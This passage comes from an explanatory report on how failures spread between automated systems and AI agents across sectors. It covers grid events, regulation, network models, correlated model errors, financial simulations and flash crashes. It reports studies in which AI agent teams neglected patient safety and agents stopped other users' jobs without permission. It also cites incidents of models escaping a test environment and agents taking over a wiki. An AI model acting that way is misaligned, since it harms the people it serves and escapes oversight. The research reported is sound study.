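| Roughly 3,000 MW | Henry's round number, which is close to the first wave alone |
| 3,779 MW, usually rounded to 3,800 | The fall in demand across PJM's whole area between 07:55:40 and 07:56:45 |
| 3,869 MW | The fall in Dominion's zone between readings at 07:56 and 07:57 |
| 4,069 MW | The two waves added together |

The sum of the waves could exceed the net fall if some data centres returned to the grid before others left it, or if other customers used more power in the meantime. That cannot fully explain the difference, because PJM's total had already fallen by 3,779 MW almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's timeline. The two organisations' clocks or methods of measurement must also differ. About 3,800 MW is the best estimate of the total because two separate measurements of the net fall are close to it.

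That was about 22% of demand in Dominion's zone and nearly 4% of demand across PJM. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz, but PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, inside the 30 that NERC's rules allow. The data centres returned within half an hour.

### Did the settings have to be identical?

Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that the problem arose because companies had copied the same designs from site to site, though no individual setting was wrong. Savalia says this left thousands of near-identical protective devices that nobody had coordinated with each other or with the grid. Engineers normally set the device closest to a fault to act first and the others to wait.

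NERC found that data centres' backup systems vary more than this description suggests. Data centres use several kinds, suppliers program them differently, and owners choose some of the settings. Some systems return to the grid automatically, while others need a person to reconnect them.

Different thresholds give little protection when a disturbance is large enough to cross all of them. Suppose that some data centres disconnect from the grid after two voltage dips in 90 seconds, and others after three, four or five. A line fault that causes two dips would disconnect only the first group, but one that causes six would disconnect them all. A regulator who wanted to know whether a group of AI agents would act together would have to ask how they respond to severe conditions, even if they behave differently in ordinary ones.

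### Two years of rule-making

NERC set up a task force on large electricity users in August 2024, a month after the first event. In its incident review in January 2025, NERC asked whether such users should have to register with it, which would make them subject to its standards. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists workshops, technical papers and guidelines over the next 18 months.

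In September 2025, NERC issued a level 2 alert with five recommendations to utilities and grid operators. Alerts at this level recommend measures and require a reply (Lauby, 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*). The replies revealed a lack of specific procedures for modelling and testing large computing sites, and a failure to coordinate the sites' protective settings with those of the grid.

NERC followed with a level 3 alert, its strongest type, in May 2026. The alert set out seven essential actions, including installing recorders, collecting better data and making sure that demand did not fall during ordinary faults. But it applied only to organisations already registered with NERC, and NERC (2026) acknowledged that its existing criteria did not cover data centres. NERC could not instruct these customers itself, so utilities had to get their cooperation.

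On 16 July, six days before the largest transfer, FERC ordered NERC to submit its first standards for computing sites by the end of the year. FERC supported NERC's existing plan but wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines" (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). It also expected rules for registering the sites by the same date.

*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises the three main standards in the drafts. Owners would have to disclose the settings that determine when a site disconnects and how it recovers, and update this information at least every 13 months. They would also have to follow grid operators' instructions and have instruments that record what happens during a disturbance.

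Sites would have to register if they use at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. According to POWER Magazine, an earlier draft set the limits at 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. The higher limits spare smaller companies some work, but forty 45 MW sites with the same counter would not have to register, and together they could remove 1,800 MW at once, more than the total lost in July 2024.

The standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), but they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, and PJM submitted a separate one (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

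Even these standards would not have required the data centres to stay connected, because NERC left minimum ride-through requirements to a second phase, expected in 2027. The duty to report unexpected disconnections and investigate their causes will also come later. Texas's ride-through rules took effect sooner, on 1 August 2026, according to POWER Magazine.

PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would bar a site from disconnecting merely because it had counted a certain number of dips. If the equipment could not work without a counter, the site would have to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds, which would have just covered the six dips in 82 seconds during the 2024 fault. The draft would also require sites to withstand very deep dips for a quarter of a second, almost four times as long as the longest dip that year.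 Existing sites would have until at least November 2027 to comply.

### Was the problem sight or authority?

Before July 2024, the grid's overseers could see little of what happened inside data centres. Operators could see that demand had fallen, but NERC learned about the counters only when it spoke to the data centres' owners afterwards. The owners had little reason to raise the matter themselves, because a data centre that switches to backup power without interrupting its customers has done its job, and its owner may record no problem.

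The mechanism was public knowledge after January 2025, but a transfer two and a half times as large still happened 18 months later. By then, the main problem was a lack of authority or a reluctance to use it. Federal law already gave FERC and NERC jurisdiction over users of the main grid as well as its owners and operators. They could probably have started registering data centres sooner, although writing technical rules for a new kind of customer takes time.

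Authority would also have helped overseers see the problem, because a utility cannot predict what a building will do if its owner keeps the settings private. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, has partly addressed this. When it doubts a site's settings, it advises planners to assume that the site will disconnect if voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and will not return during the simulation. An owner who can prove that the site performs better gets a more favourable assumption. Like Mehta's rule for AI labs that disclose too little, this gives companies a reason to share information.

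The Virginia record gives some support to people who want sector regulators to keep the job. NERC, a body responsible for electricity, traced a problem into another industry and identified the cause within six months, without a central authority to help it. But the signal was unusually clear, because a sudden change in a data centre's demand shows up on the grid within seconds, whatever the cause. NERC would not have noticed if the data centres had instead sent faulty schedules to hospitals while using the same amount of power.

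### Texas, 2021: when two sectors need each other

Gas and electricity in Texas had a more dangerous connection. Many power stations there burn gas, and much of the equipment that extracts, processes and moves gas needs electricity. The state's Public Utility Commission oversees electricity, while the Railroad Commission, despite its name, oversees oil and gas.

In February 2021, extreme cold froze equipment at gas wells and power stations while people were using more electricity for heating. ERCOT ordered utilities to cut power to customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Some of those cuts reached gas facilities, which then supplied less fuel to the power stations. At the worst point, the ordered cuts totaled 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power and over 200 died.

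The loop made the crisis worse but did not start it. A joint inquiry by FERC, NERC and regional reliability bodies found that freezing equipment and fuel shortages caused most of the failures at power stations. It also found that most of the gas production and processing facilities it surveyed were not on the lists that would have protected them from power cuts. Utilities would not know to spare a gas compressor unless someone had told them that a power station depended on it.

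Each authority could see a crisis in its own sector, but they lacked a reliable map of the connections between sectors. They would have needed that map before the storm, because operators had very little time to investigate once it began. For more than four minutes, the grid's frequency was low enough that many generators would have disconnected automatically if it had stayed there for nine minutes.

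This connection was foreseeable, because federal investigators had reported after a smaller freeze in 2011 that power cuts reduced gas production. They had also recommended better protection against cold, but Texas did not require most of it until after the 2021 disaster. The legislature then ordered the two commissions and other state bodies to map the electricity supply chain together and identify critical gas facilities.

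This is the kind of coordination that supporters of sector regulation want, but it also shows that regulators may need an order from a higher authority before they coordinate. The mapping was manageable because a gas compressor stays in one place and has a known electricity supplier. A company can change the model behind an AI agent in an afternoon, so a similar map of agents would go out of date much faster.

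### Italy, 2003: a warning by telephone

The failure that caused the Italian blackout of 2003 crossed a border between countries rather than a boundary between sectors. At about three in the morning on 28 September, a line in Switzerland carrying power towards Italy came too close to a tree and disconnected. Its power shifted to other lines, one of which could carry the extra load for only about 15 minutes.

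The Swiss operator could see the overload, and about ten minutes after the first failure it telephoned the Italian operator to ask for a 300 MW reduction in imports. The Italians made the reduction within another ten minutes, but it was too small. The overloaded line sagged, touched a tree and disconnected 24 minutes after the first failure. The rest of Italy's links to its neighbours failed within seconds, and almost the whole country lost power less than three minutes later. The blackout affected more than 50 million people.

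The inquiry by Europe's grid operators criticised the lack of urgency in the response. One overseer had seen the problem, had a telephone line to the other, and received the help it asked for, but it asked too late and for too little. A duty to share warnings would therefore be of limited use unless recipients know how serious the problem is and how long they have to act.

### A model of networks that depend on each other

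The Italian blackout became the main example in an influential theory of how failures spread between sectors. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) described a loop in which failed power stations disabled communication equipment, and the loss of communications disabled more power stations. They then studied an abstract model of two networks, which can represent electricity and communications.

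Each power station in the model depends on one communication node, which depends on that same power station. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected group in its own network. The failure proceeds in steps:

1. Some power stations fail at random.
2. Their loss cuts other stations off from the largest group, and those stop working too.
3. Every communication node whose partner has stopped also stops.
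4. The communication network breaks into pieces, and only the largest piece keeps working.
5. The power stations whose partners have now stopped fail in turn, and the process repeats until nothing changes.

Suppose each node has an average of four random links within its own network, the networks are very large, and a share p of the power stations survives the initial failure. The share x that still works at the end satisfies:

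x = p(1 − e^(−4x))²

The bracket is squared, unlike in the single-network case, because a node has to stay connected in both networks. A single network with these links keeps a large connected group until 75% of its nodes have failed at random, but the interdependent pair collapses completely after a failure of about 39%.

The change is also abrupt. If 35% of the power stations fail at first, about 46% still work at the end, but if 40% fail, none do. The share still working never settles between 31% and zero, whereas the connected part of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing.

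The early rounds could mislead an operator into thinking the failure was dying out. After an initial failure of 40%, the largest working group of power stations contains about 53% of the original number, and the largest working group of communication nodes then contains 43%. As the failure passes back and forth, the next figures are 39%, 36% and 34%. Each of these rounds does less damage than the one before, but the losses later speed up and the whole system collapses. An overseer who could see only one of the networks would be even less likely to recognise the danger.

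Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few highly connected nodes could make interdependent networks more fragile. In a single network, such nodes usually make random failures less harmful, because most failures hit nodes with few links. But when two networks depend on each other, a highly connected power station may rely on a communication node with few links.

### What the model leaves out

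Electricity does not behave as it does in the model. A town cut off from the main grid can keep its lights on if it has a generator and enough control over supply and demand, but it would count as failed in the model. When a real line fails, its power also shifts to other lines and may overload one far away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared simple measures of connection with simulations of power flow and found that the simple measures could be misleading about which parts of a grid were vulnerable.

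The Italian evidence for the model is also weaker than the model's fame might suggest. The official inquiry attributed the blackout mainly to overloaded lines, unstable flows and falling voltage, and did not need a loop between power stations and communications to explain it.

A more basic criticism is that links can prevent failures as well as spread them. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, built a more realistic model of a grid and its communications, in which operators could use the communication network to adjust power stations and reduce demand during a cascade. In all but the most extreme version of the model, more connection between the networks made the grid less vulnerable.

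Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012) found a related result for networks that share load. A few links let one network absorb some of its neighbour's excess load, but too many let large failures spread between them, so an intermediate number was best.

These findings count against any general rule that AI agents in different sectors should have as few links as possible. A hospital's agent that can learn of a courier's delay may be able to order supplies elsewhere. The risk from a link depends largely on whether the hospital can manage when it fails. If staff can telephone another supplier, losing the agent is an inconvenience. Buldyrev's assumption that one failure causes the other becomes much more realistic if the hospital has got rid of the staff and records it would need to make that call.

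### Four weak signals

The disappearance of 1,500 MW in Virginia was obvious without sophisticated methods. A failure between AI agents might be harder to spot, because each sector might show only a slight change. Supporters of a central body hope it could combine these changes into a clear warning.

Suppose that four regulators, for electricity, health, transport and finance, each count unexplained failures every hour and sound an alarm when the count is three standard deviations above normal. One hour, all four counts are 1.6 standard deviations above normal. A rise of that size is common enough in any one sector that none of the regulators reacts.

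If the sectors normally vary independently, a central analyst can add the four deviations and divide by the square root of four:

6.4/√4 = 3.2

The combined result crosses the threshold and the alarm sounds. Four small increases at once are much less likely to be a coincidence than one.

But sectors do not normally vary independently. Bad weather, public holidays and internet problems affect them all. Suppose the correlation between any two is 0.2. The variance of the sum is then 4 + 12 × 0.2 = 6.4, because there are four sectors and each is correlated with three others. The correct calculation is:

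6.4/√6.4 ≈ 2.5

The alarm does not sound. The same four observations are more likely to have an ordinary shared cause, and the analyst should require more evidence before acting.

Ignoring the correlation would produce too many false alarms. If normal variation follows a bell curve and the analyst checks every hour, an alarm set correctly at three standard deviations would go off by chance about 12 times a year. If the analyst wrongly assumed independence, it would go off by chance about 78 times a year, and staff would probably start to ignore it.

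Fairly small errors in the correlation matter, because with these four signals the alarm sounds only if the correlation is below about 0.046. The analyst would need roughly 1,600 independent observations to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero with reasonable confidence. Collecting that many would take a little over two months with hourly data and about 31 years with weekly reports. A central body would therefore need frequent data from ordinary periods as well as reports of serious incidents.

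Adding more sectors could weaken the combined signal. If the same four signals came from a group of ten sectors and the other six were exactly normal, the combined result under independence would be only 6.4/√10, or about 2.0. The analyst would have to know which sectors to combine, perhaps those whose agents used the same model. A map of dependencies would help here, as it would have in Texas.

### From relays to agents

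The Virginia mechanism could apply quite directly to AI agents. Suppose hundreds of companies set their agents to switch to another model provider after three failed requests in a minute. The first provider has a brief fault, and its software restarts the service three times. All the agents switch at once. The second provider cannot handle the demand, its requests start to fail, and the agents that normally use it leave as well. Each company has a sensible backup plan, but nobody has checked what happens when all the companies use their plans at the same time.

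The agents' owners might regard the switch as a success, as the data centres' operators did. The second provider would see an unusual surge in demand but might not know that the first provider's restart routine had caused it. A regulator would need the settings from both sides, which might be in private contracts or code.

The grid's record is less reassuring for oversight of AI because physics makes large grid disturbances easier to detect. Supply and demand must stay in balance across the whole grid, so a large disturbance changes a frequency that every operator can measure. AI agents have no equivalent measure, since a wrong stock figure, a delayed operation and a rejected loan have no common unit, and a serious failure might leave the total number of transactions unchanged. Agents' behaviour can also change with a new instruction or model, while a protective relay usually keeps its setting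 until an engineer alters it.

Researchers could use past incidents to test whether sector regulators working together or a central body would better detect failures that cross sectors. They would need cases in which AI agents had spread a failure from one sector to another, and the data each regulator ordinarily collected in the days around it. They would mix this with data from uneventful periods and give it to analysts who did not know which was which. One group would examine each sector separately and share anything suspicious, as coordinating regulators would. Another would see all the data together, as a central body would.

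If the first group found most of the failures early enough to reduce the harm, there would be little need for a central watcher to detect them. If only the second group found them, without many false alarms, pooling data would have a clear advantage. If neither group could find them, better access to regulators' existing data would not help much, and the case for relying on the operators of shared infrastructure or changing the links beforehand would be stronger.

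## Do AI agents fail together?

Northern Virginia's data centres disconnected from the grid together partly because their owners had set them to respond to voltage dips in similar ways. AI agents could fail together for a similar reason, or because the models inside them make the same mistakes. A group of agents could also fail at a job that any one of them would have done well alone. Researchers have found some evidence for each of these possibilities, but nearly all of it comes from exams, simulations and small teams of agents, and hardly any from agents at work in different sectors.

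### Models that make the same mistakes

Two good models will usually agree because both are right, so their agreement is little evidence of shared faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. If a question has three wrong answers, two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. The researchers found that models' errors were correlated, and much more so for accurate models and for models that shared a developer or a basic design.

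The link with accuracy matters because models have improved a lot since that work appeared in June 2025. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of tasks and share half of their failures, so both fail on 5% of tasks. If better versions each fail on 2% of tasks but share nine-tenths of their failures, both fail on 1.8%. Joint failures are then rarer, but a company that uses one model to check the other catches a tenth of the other's mistakes instead of half.

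A test on Colombian law shows that using more models can add little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of them, at least one model had the right answer. If the 15 models had each been right only 75% of the time but made mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

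AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. Across 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different developers. Three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. One of the models was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the exact figure is partly out of date. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, and the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Some correlation is also expected among good forecasters, because they all miss in the same direction when something happens that everyone had good reason to think unlikely.

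These results are strong evidence against the idea that a company gets independent judgements by buying from several developers, but weaker evidence that agents will fail at the same time. A model that misreads a Colombian statute will mislead every lawyer who asks about that statute, but the lawyers will ask on different days. Companies also give their agents different instructions, data and tools, which could make the agents' behaviour less alike than their exam answers.

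### What the central banks are testing

Project Logos, a simulated financial market that the Bank of England is running with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), should give more direct evidence. AI agents built on language models act as portfolio managers in the simulation (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The central banks will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions. They want to see how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

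The comparison with fixed rules is useful because simple software can herd too. If both kinds of manager sold together after the same bad news, the language models would not be the cause. But the project covers only portfolio allocation, so even a clear result would not show whether a failure in finance could reach a hospital. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and had reported no results.

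### A simulation of AI-managed wealth

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, reports results from a related simulation of a market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. Each agent reads the market, forms a view, chooses investments, checks the client's risk and trades. The market contains 20 large American stocks. Prices move with the stocks' real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, and also in response to the agents' trades.

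Kohli took the models' market shares from usage data. One provider had 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide in September 2026, while the market for business customers was more evenly split. Using the consumer shares, and assuming that 40% of the variation in an agent's views came from its client's circumstances, the views of any number of agents were equivalent to those of about two independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise that figure only to 3.5, because different providers' models also tend to agree.

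The market did not crash more often when one provider dominated. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the whole market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was at least 1.41% when agents managed 5% of the market's value and at least 2.16% when they managed 15%, but it did not grow with the dominant provider's share.

The reason is that an agent's view is mostly about which stocks to prefer. If a model rates one company poorly, its agents sell that stock and buy others, so little money leaves the market as a whole. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules that made agents cut risk. Half the agents sold when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved their risky holdings after a client had lost 15%. Clients also talked to their agents more after large price movements, which increased trading just when the market was under strain.

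The AI agents' speed made the falls worse. Kohli compared the agents with an older kind of automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, at staggered times. The AI agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, depending on how much of the market they managed. A supervisor watching ordinary volatility would have missed the danger, because agents managing 15% of the market raised annual volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%.

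The agents did the most damage in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall deepened from about 40% to about 48%. In a replay of the slower 2008 decline, the agents slightly raised the market's lowest point because they sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom.

### Where model concentration did matter

A provider's size mattered a great deal when its model went wrong. Kohli gave one provider's agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days, as a poisoned news source might.

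| Agents that received the false view | Largest fall it caused |
|---|---|
| One of ten equal providers (10% of agents) | 0.19% |
| Largest business provider (40%) | 0.67% |
| Largest consumer provider (80%) | 1.05% |
| Every provider, with consumer market shares | 1.22% |
| Every provider, with ten equal shares | 1.28% |

Using several AI providers limits the damage from a fault in one of them, but it doesn't protect against a false report that all their systems read.

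Kohli also concludes that concentration causes crowding, in which many clients pile into or out of the same stocks, but the evidence for this is weaker. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones did not measurably change sharp movements between stocks in the standard simulation, and reduced them by only about 5% when agents acted more boldly on their views. Tailoring the agents' views more closely to individual clients reduced these movements by 10% to 15%. Shared views probably do cause crowding, but splitting clients among more providers does little to reduce it while the providers' models agree so often.

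### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated clients and price histories, so differences in the results came from the remedy.

| Remedy | Change in rare market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | No measurable change |
| Views tailored more closely to each client | 6% larger |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | 12% larger |
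| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A limit on agents' trading when their combined orders grow too large | 35% smaller |
| Different risk rules for different agents | 52% smaller |
| Spread trades, a trading limit and different risk rules together | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. It also made the trading limit almost unnecessary. The limit applied on about 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% with the other two remedies in place. Randomly changing the agents' views was the worst option, because it made clients pay for a lot of pointless trading.

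The best remedy depended on the rule that triggered the selling. When all the agents sold in response to volatility, varying their thresholds and how they measured volatility cut the falls by 65%, while slower trading cut them by 19%. When they all sold in response to losses, slower trading worked better. A regulator who required only more variety could easily choose the wrong kind.

These results count against part of Nagaraj and Lee's case for limiting dependence on any one model. A cap would reduce the harm from a single faulty model, but in Kohli's market it would not reduce ordinary selling in a crisis. The results do support the broader argument for changing systems beforehand, since spreading trades and varying risk rules have to happen before the crisis starts.

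However, Kohli's agents follow programmed rules and are not language models. The simulation assigns their risk rules independently of the model they use. In a real product, the model might determine when to cut risk, so thousands of agents that share a model might also share rules for when to sell. Concentration could then matter much more than it does in the simulation.

The other limits are more familiar. Nobody yet has good data on how much agents trade, so their share of the market is an assumption. The simulated market has no bonds or currencies, and no investors who buy cheaply when the agents sell, as real ones might. The direction of the results is more believable than the percentages. The results also cover only finance, and part of the explanation for them is specific to it, because an agent that sells one stock normally buys another. An agent that wrongly cancels a hospital appointment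 doesn't offset the error by creating a correct appointment elsewhere.

### Estimating correlation from totals

A supervisor could find out whether real agents trade alike without seeing any client's account. Each platform would first rescale every client's daily net trade so that its average is zero and its variance is one. It would then add up its clients' figures, and the supervisor would combine the platforms' totals into a single number, S. For N clients with an average correlation of r, the average of S² over many days is:

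N + N(N − 1)r

If 1,000 clients' agents act independently, the average of S² is 1,000 and a typical total is about 32, because some clients' buying mostly cancels others' selling. If the correlation r is 0.3, the average is 300,700 and a typical total is about 548. The supervisor can therefore estimate the correlation from the size of the totals.

Platforms don't even have to reveal their own totals. They can add secret numbers to them that cancel out when the supervisor combines the totals. For example, one platform might add 50 and another subtract 50. Kohli also adds a little random noise to the combined figure to protect individual clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise changed the estimated number of independent decision-makers by about 0.2%. But a trading limit that relied on the same noisy data wrongly took effect on many extra days. This problem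 disappeared with ten million clients.

The method works better for a normal year than for a crisis. Kohli's formula gives a standard error of about 9% for an estimate from 250 trading days, but about 45% for one from ten days. If agents started to copy one another only during a panic, the panic might be over before the estimate was reliable.

A high correlation between agents' trades does not necessarily mean a high risk of a crash. Kohli generated 240 simulated economies and tried to predict the size of rare falls in each. The correlation between trades was almost useless for this, and so was the concentration of providers. A measure that combined the size of swings in the agents' total trading with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation. A supervisor can calculate the size of those swings from totals.

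### Teams of agents that leave gaps

Agents can also fail as a group because of how they divide their work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight programming agents. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

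The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445. The researchers wanted to know which goal the agents would give up.

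Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's software missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and five or less for the remaining two. A program that treated everyone would have caught every case, so the gap reflects a change of priorities more than worse programming.

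The researchers attribute most of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed patients or try to fix the fault. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That is good evidence for the explanation in this task, but the explanation worked less well in another, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, only three points. An operator therefore could not predict a team's behaviour from how capable its model was, or even from its record on another task.

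Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with a lead agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it.

### A separate agent for each user

Srinivasan and colleagues' agents worked for one employer on one project, but agents that belong to different people may also have different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios with up to five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. It compared a single agent acting for everyone with separate agents, one per user, that could exchange messages.

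Separate agents did worse in all four settings. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them, as a percentage of the best possible outcome, were:

| What users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone, in groups of four and eight |
| A queue for adding code to a project | 92% | 81% | 97% |
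| A clinic's full calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

The causes differed. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing as groups grew. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents using the OpenAI and Alibaba models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, while Opus 5's agents never did. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often knew that a patient was urgent but booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

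In the clinic, several models did at least as well when agents could not message each other and relied on shared patient notes. Opus 5 succeeded about 81% of the time without messages and 70% with them.

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips in which one user had made a special request. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the message. The researchers reran failed attempts with a simple platform check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded on the rerun, compared with 46% without it. Putting one agent in charge of the order hardly helped. A platform operator could add such a check without understanding anyone's goals, which supports the case for giving operators part of the job of watching for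 these failures.

Both experiments study groups of between four and 52 agents, not economies, and the agents in each group shared a workspace, a calendar or something similar. Each group ran on a single model, so the results cannot show whether a mix of models would have done better. Having a single agent act for everyone is also rarely an option when the users are rival companies. The experiments do show that agents' good behaviour when alone is a poor guide to how they will behave as a group.

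### What agents do at present

Agents can bring down a market or a hospital system only if people let them act, and in many fields they still mostly advise. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mainly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Shoppers mostly let agents recommend products but made the purchases themselves. She thought both could change quickly.

By the autumn, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had looked at what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It warned that volatility and pressure on firms' ready cash could increase as the use of agents spread, but did not report that this had happened.

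Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, described a more immediate risk in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech in Milan on 16 November. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), he said that banks may be unable to confirm whether an agent trying to act in a customer's account has the customer's permission. He added that even authorised agents could speed up bank runs and overwhelm the usual safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) adds that large banks have already reported agents trying to get into accounts, though Barr gave no figures.

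A run on a bank by AI agents remains hypothetical. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that experts thought technical obstacles and customers' reluctance to move their money made one unlikely any time soon. About 87% of the contacts in the Federal Reserve's survey named AI as a risk to financial stability. This is not strong evidence that such a run is likely, because Reuters reports that they pointed to cyber attacks, the financing of AI companies and a possible fall in share prices.

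Software development may be further along than banking. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that one coding agent, Claude Code, would write over 20% of the public changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, by the end of 2026. Programmers' agents already interact in shared projects and queues, so failures between them may appear there first.

### Has it happened yet?

Paliskara and colleagues name two real cases of serious harm from groups of agents. In one, agents took over a public wiki in Germany. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet (AFP, *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, 2026). In both cases, one developer's agents harmed an outside organisation. Neither is a documented cascade between different organisations' agents or an example of agents in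 different sectors failing together.

This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. A wrong stock figure that passed through three companies' agents would probably look like three ordinary mistakes, and most companies have no duty to report such mistakes to anyone who could connect them.

Shared software can spread a failure across sectors. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. A bad update to a widely used AI model could cause similar disruption, but the extent would depend on how many essential services had given their agents work that staff could no longer take back.

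### Measuring it in live use

To settle the question, researchers would need to measure failures among agents at work. Hospitals and couriers could record how far their agents' failures rose above the normal level each hour. Bad weather would also raise both figures, so a correlation between them would not be enough. Researchers would need to compare hospital-courier pairs that use the same model with pairs that use different ones.

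Suppose the correlation was 0.15 where agents shared a model and 0.10 where they did not. The 0.05 difference would be an estimate of the shared model's effect. A year of hourly readings provides 8,760 data points. If those were roughly independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.015, small enough to distinguish 0.05 from zero.

Organisations that choose the same model may be alike in other ways, however, and a yearly average could hide one disastrous morning. Model providers could address the first problem by sending each update to a random half of their customers a day before the rest. Researchers would then count the failures in each half, sector by sector. They would also need to know which agents interacted, because a fault that spread from the updated half to the other would make the two counts misleadingly similar. After enough updates, the counts would show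 how often one change to a model makes agents in several sectors fail on the same day, and how many fail when it does.

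## Can a watcher act in time? The record of flash crashes

Financial markets had fast automated trading, close supervision and detailed records long before AI agents existed, so they offer some of the best evidence on whether anyone can stop a failure between automated systems once it has started. The trading programs were much simpler than AI agents, but they belonged to competing firms, reacted to one another in fractions of a second and mostly worked as designed.

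### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices had been falling all day on 6 May 2010, largely because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. According to the final report of the two federal agencies that investigated, published in September 2010, the company's program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

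At first, high-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts. These firms use software that trades within fractions of a second, and they seldom hold anything for long. By 2:41 they held more than they wanted and began to sell too. With few other buyers, they passed the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more.

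This trading sped up the original sale. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the fund company's program would sell 900 in the next. If the high-frequency firms then resold contracts to one another until volume reached 30,000, the program would sell 2,700, even though no new buyers had arrived. High volume usually means a large seller will find plenty of buyers, but it was a misleading sign that afternoon.

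The fall spread from futures to shares through ordinary arbitrage. When the futures became cheaper than the shares they track, traders bought futures and sold shares, or funds that hold shares, to profit from the difference. Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44, the futures and the largest such fund each fell by about 3%. The futures then lost another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

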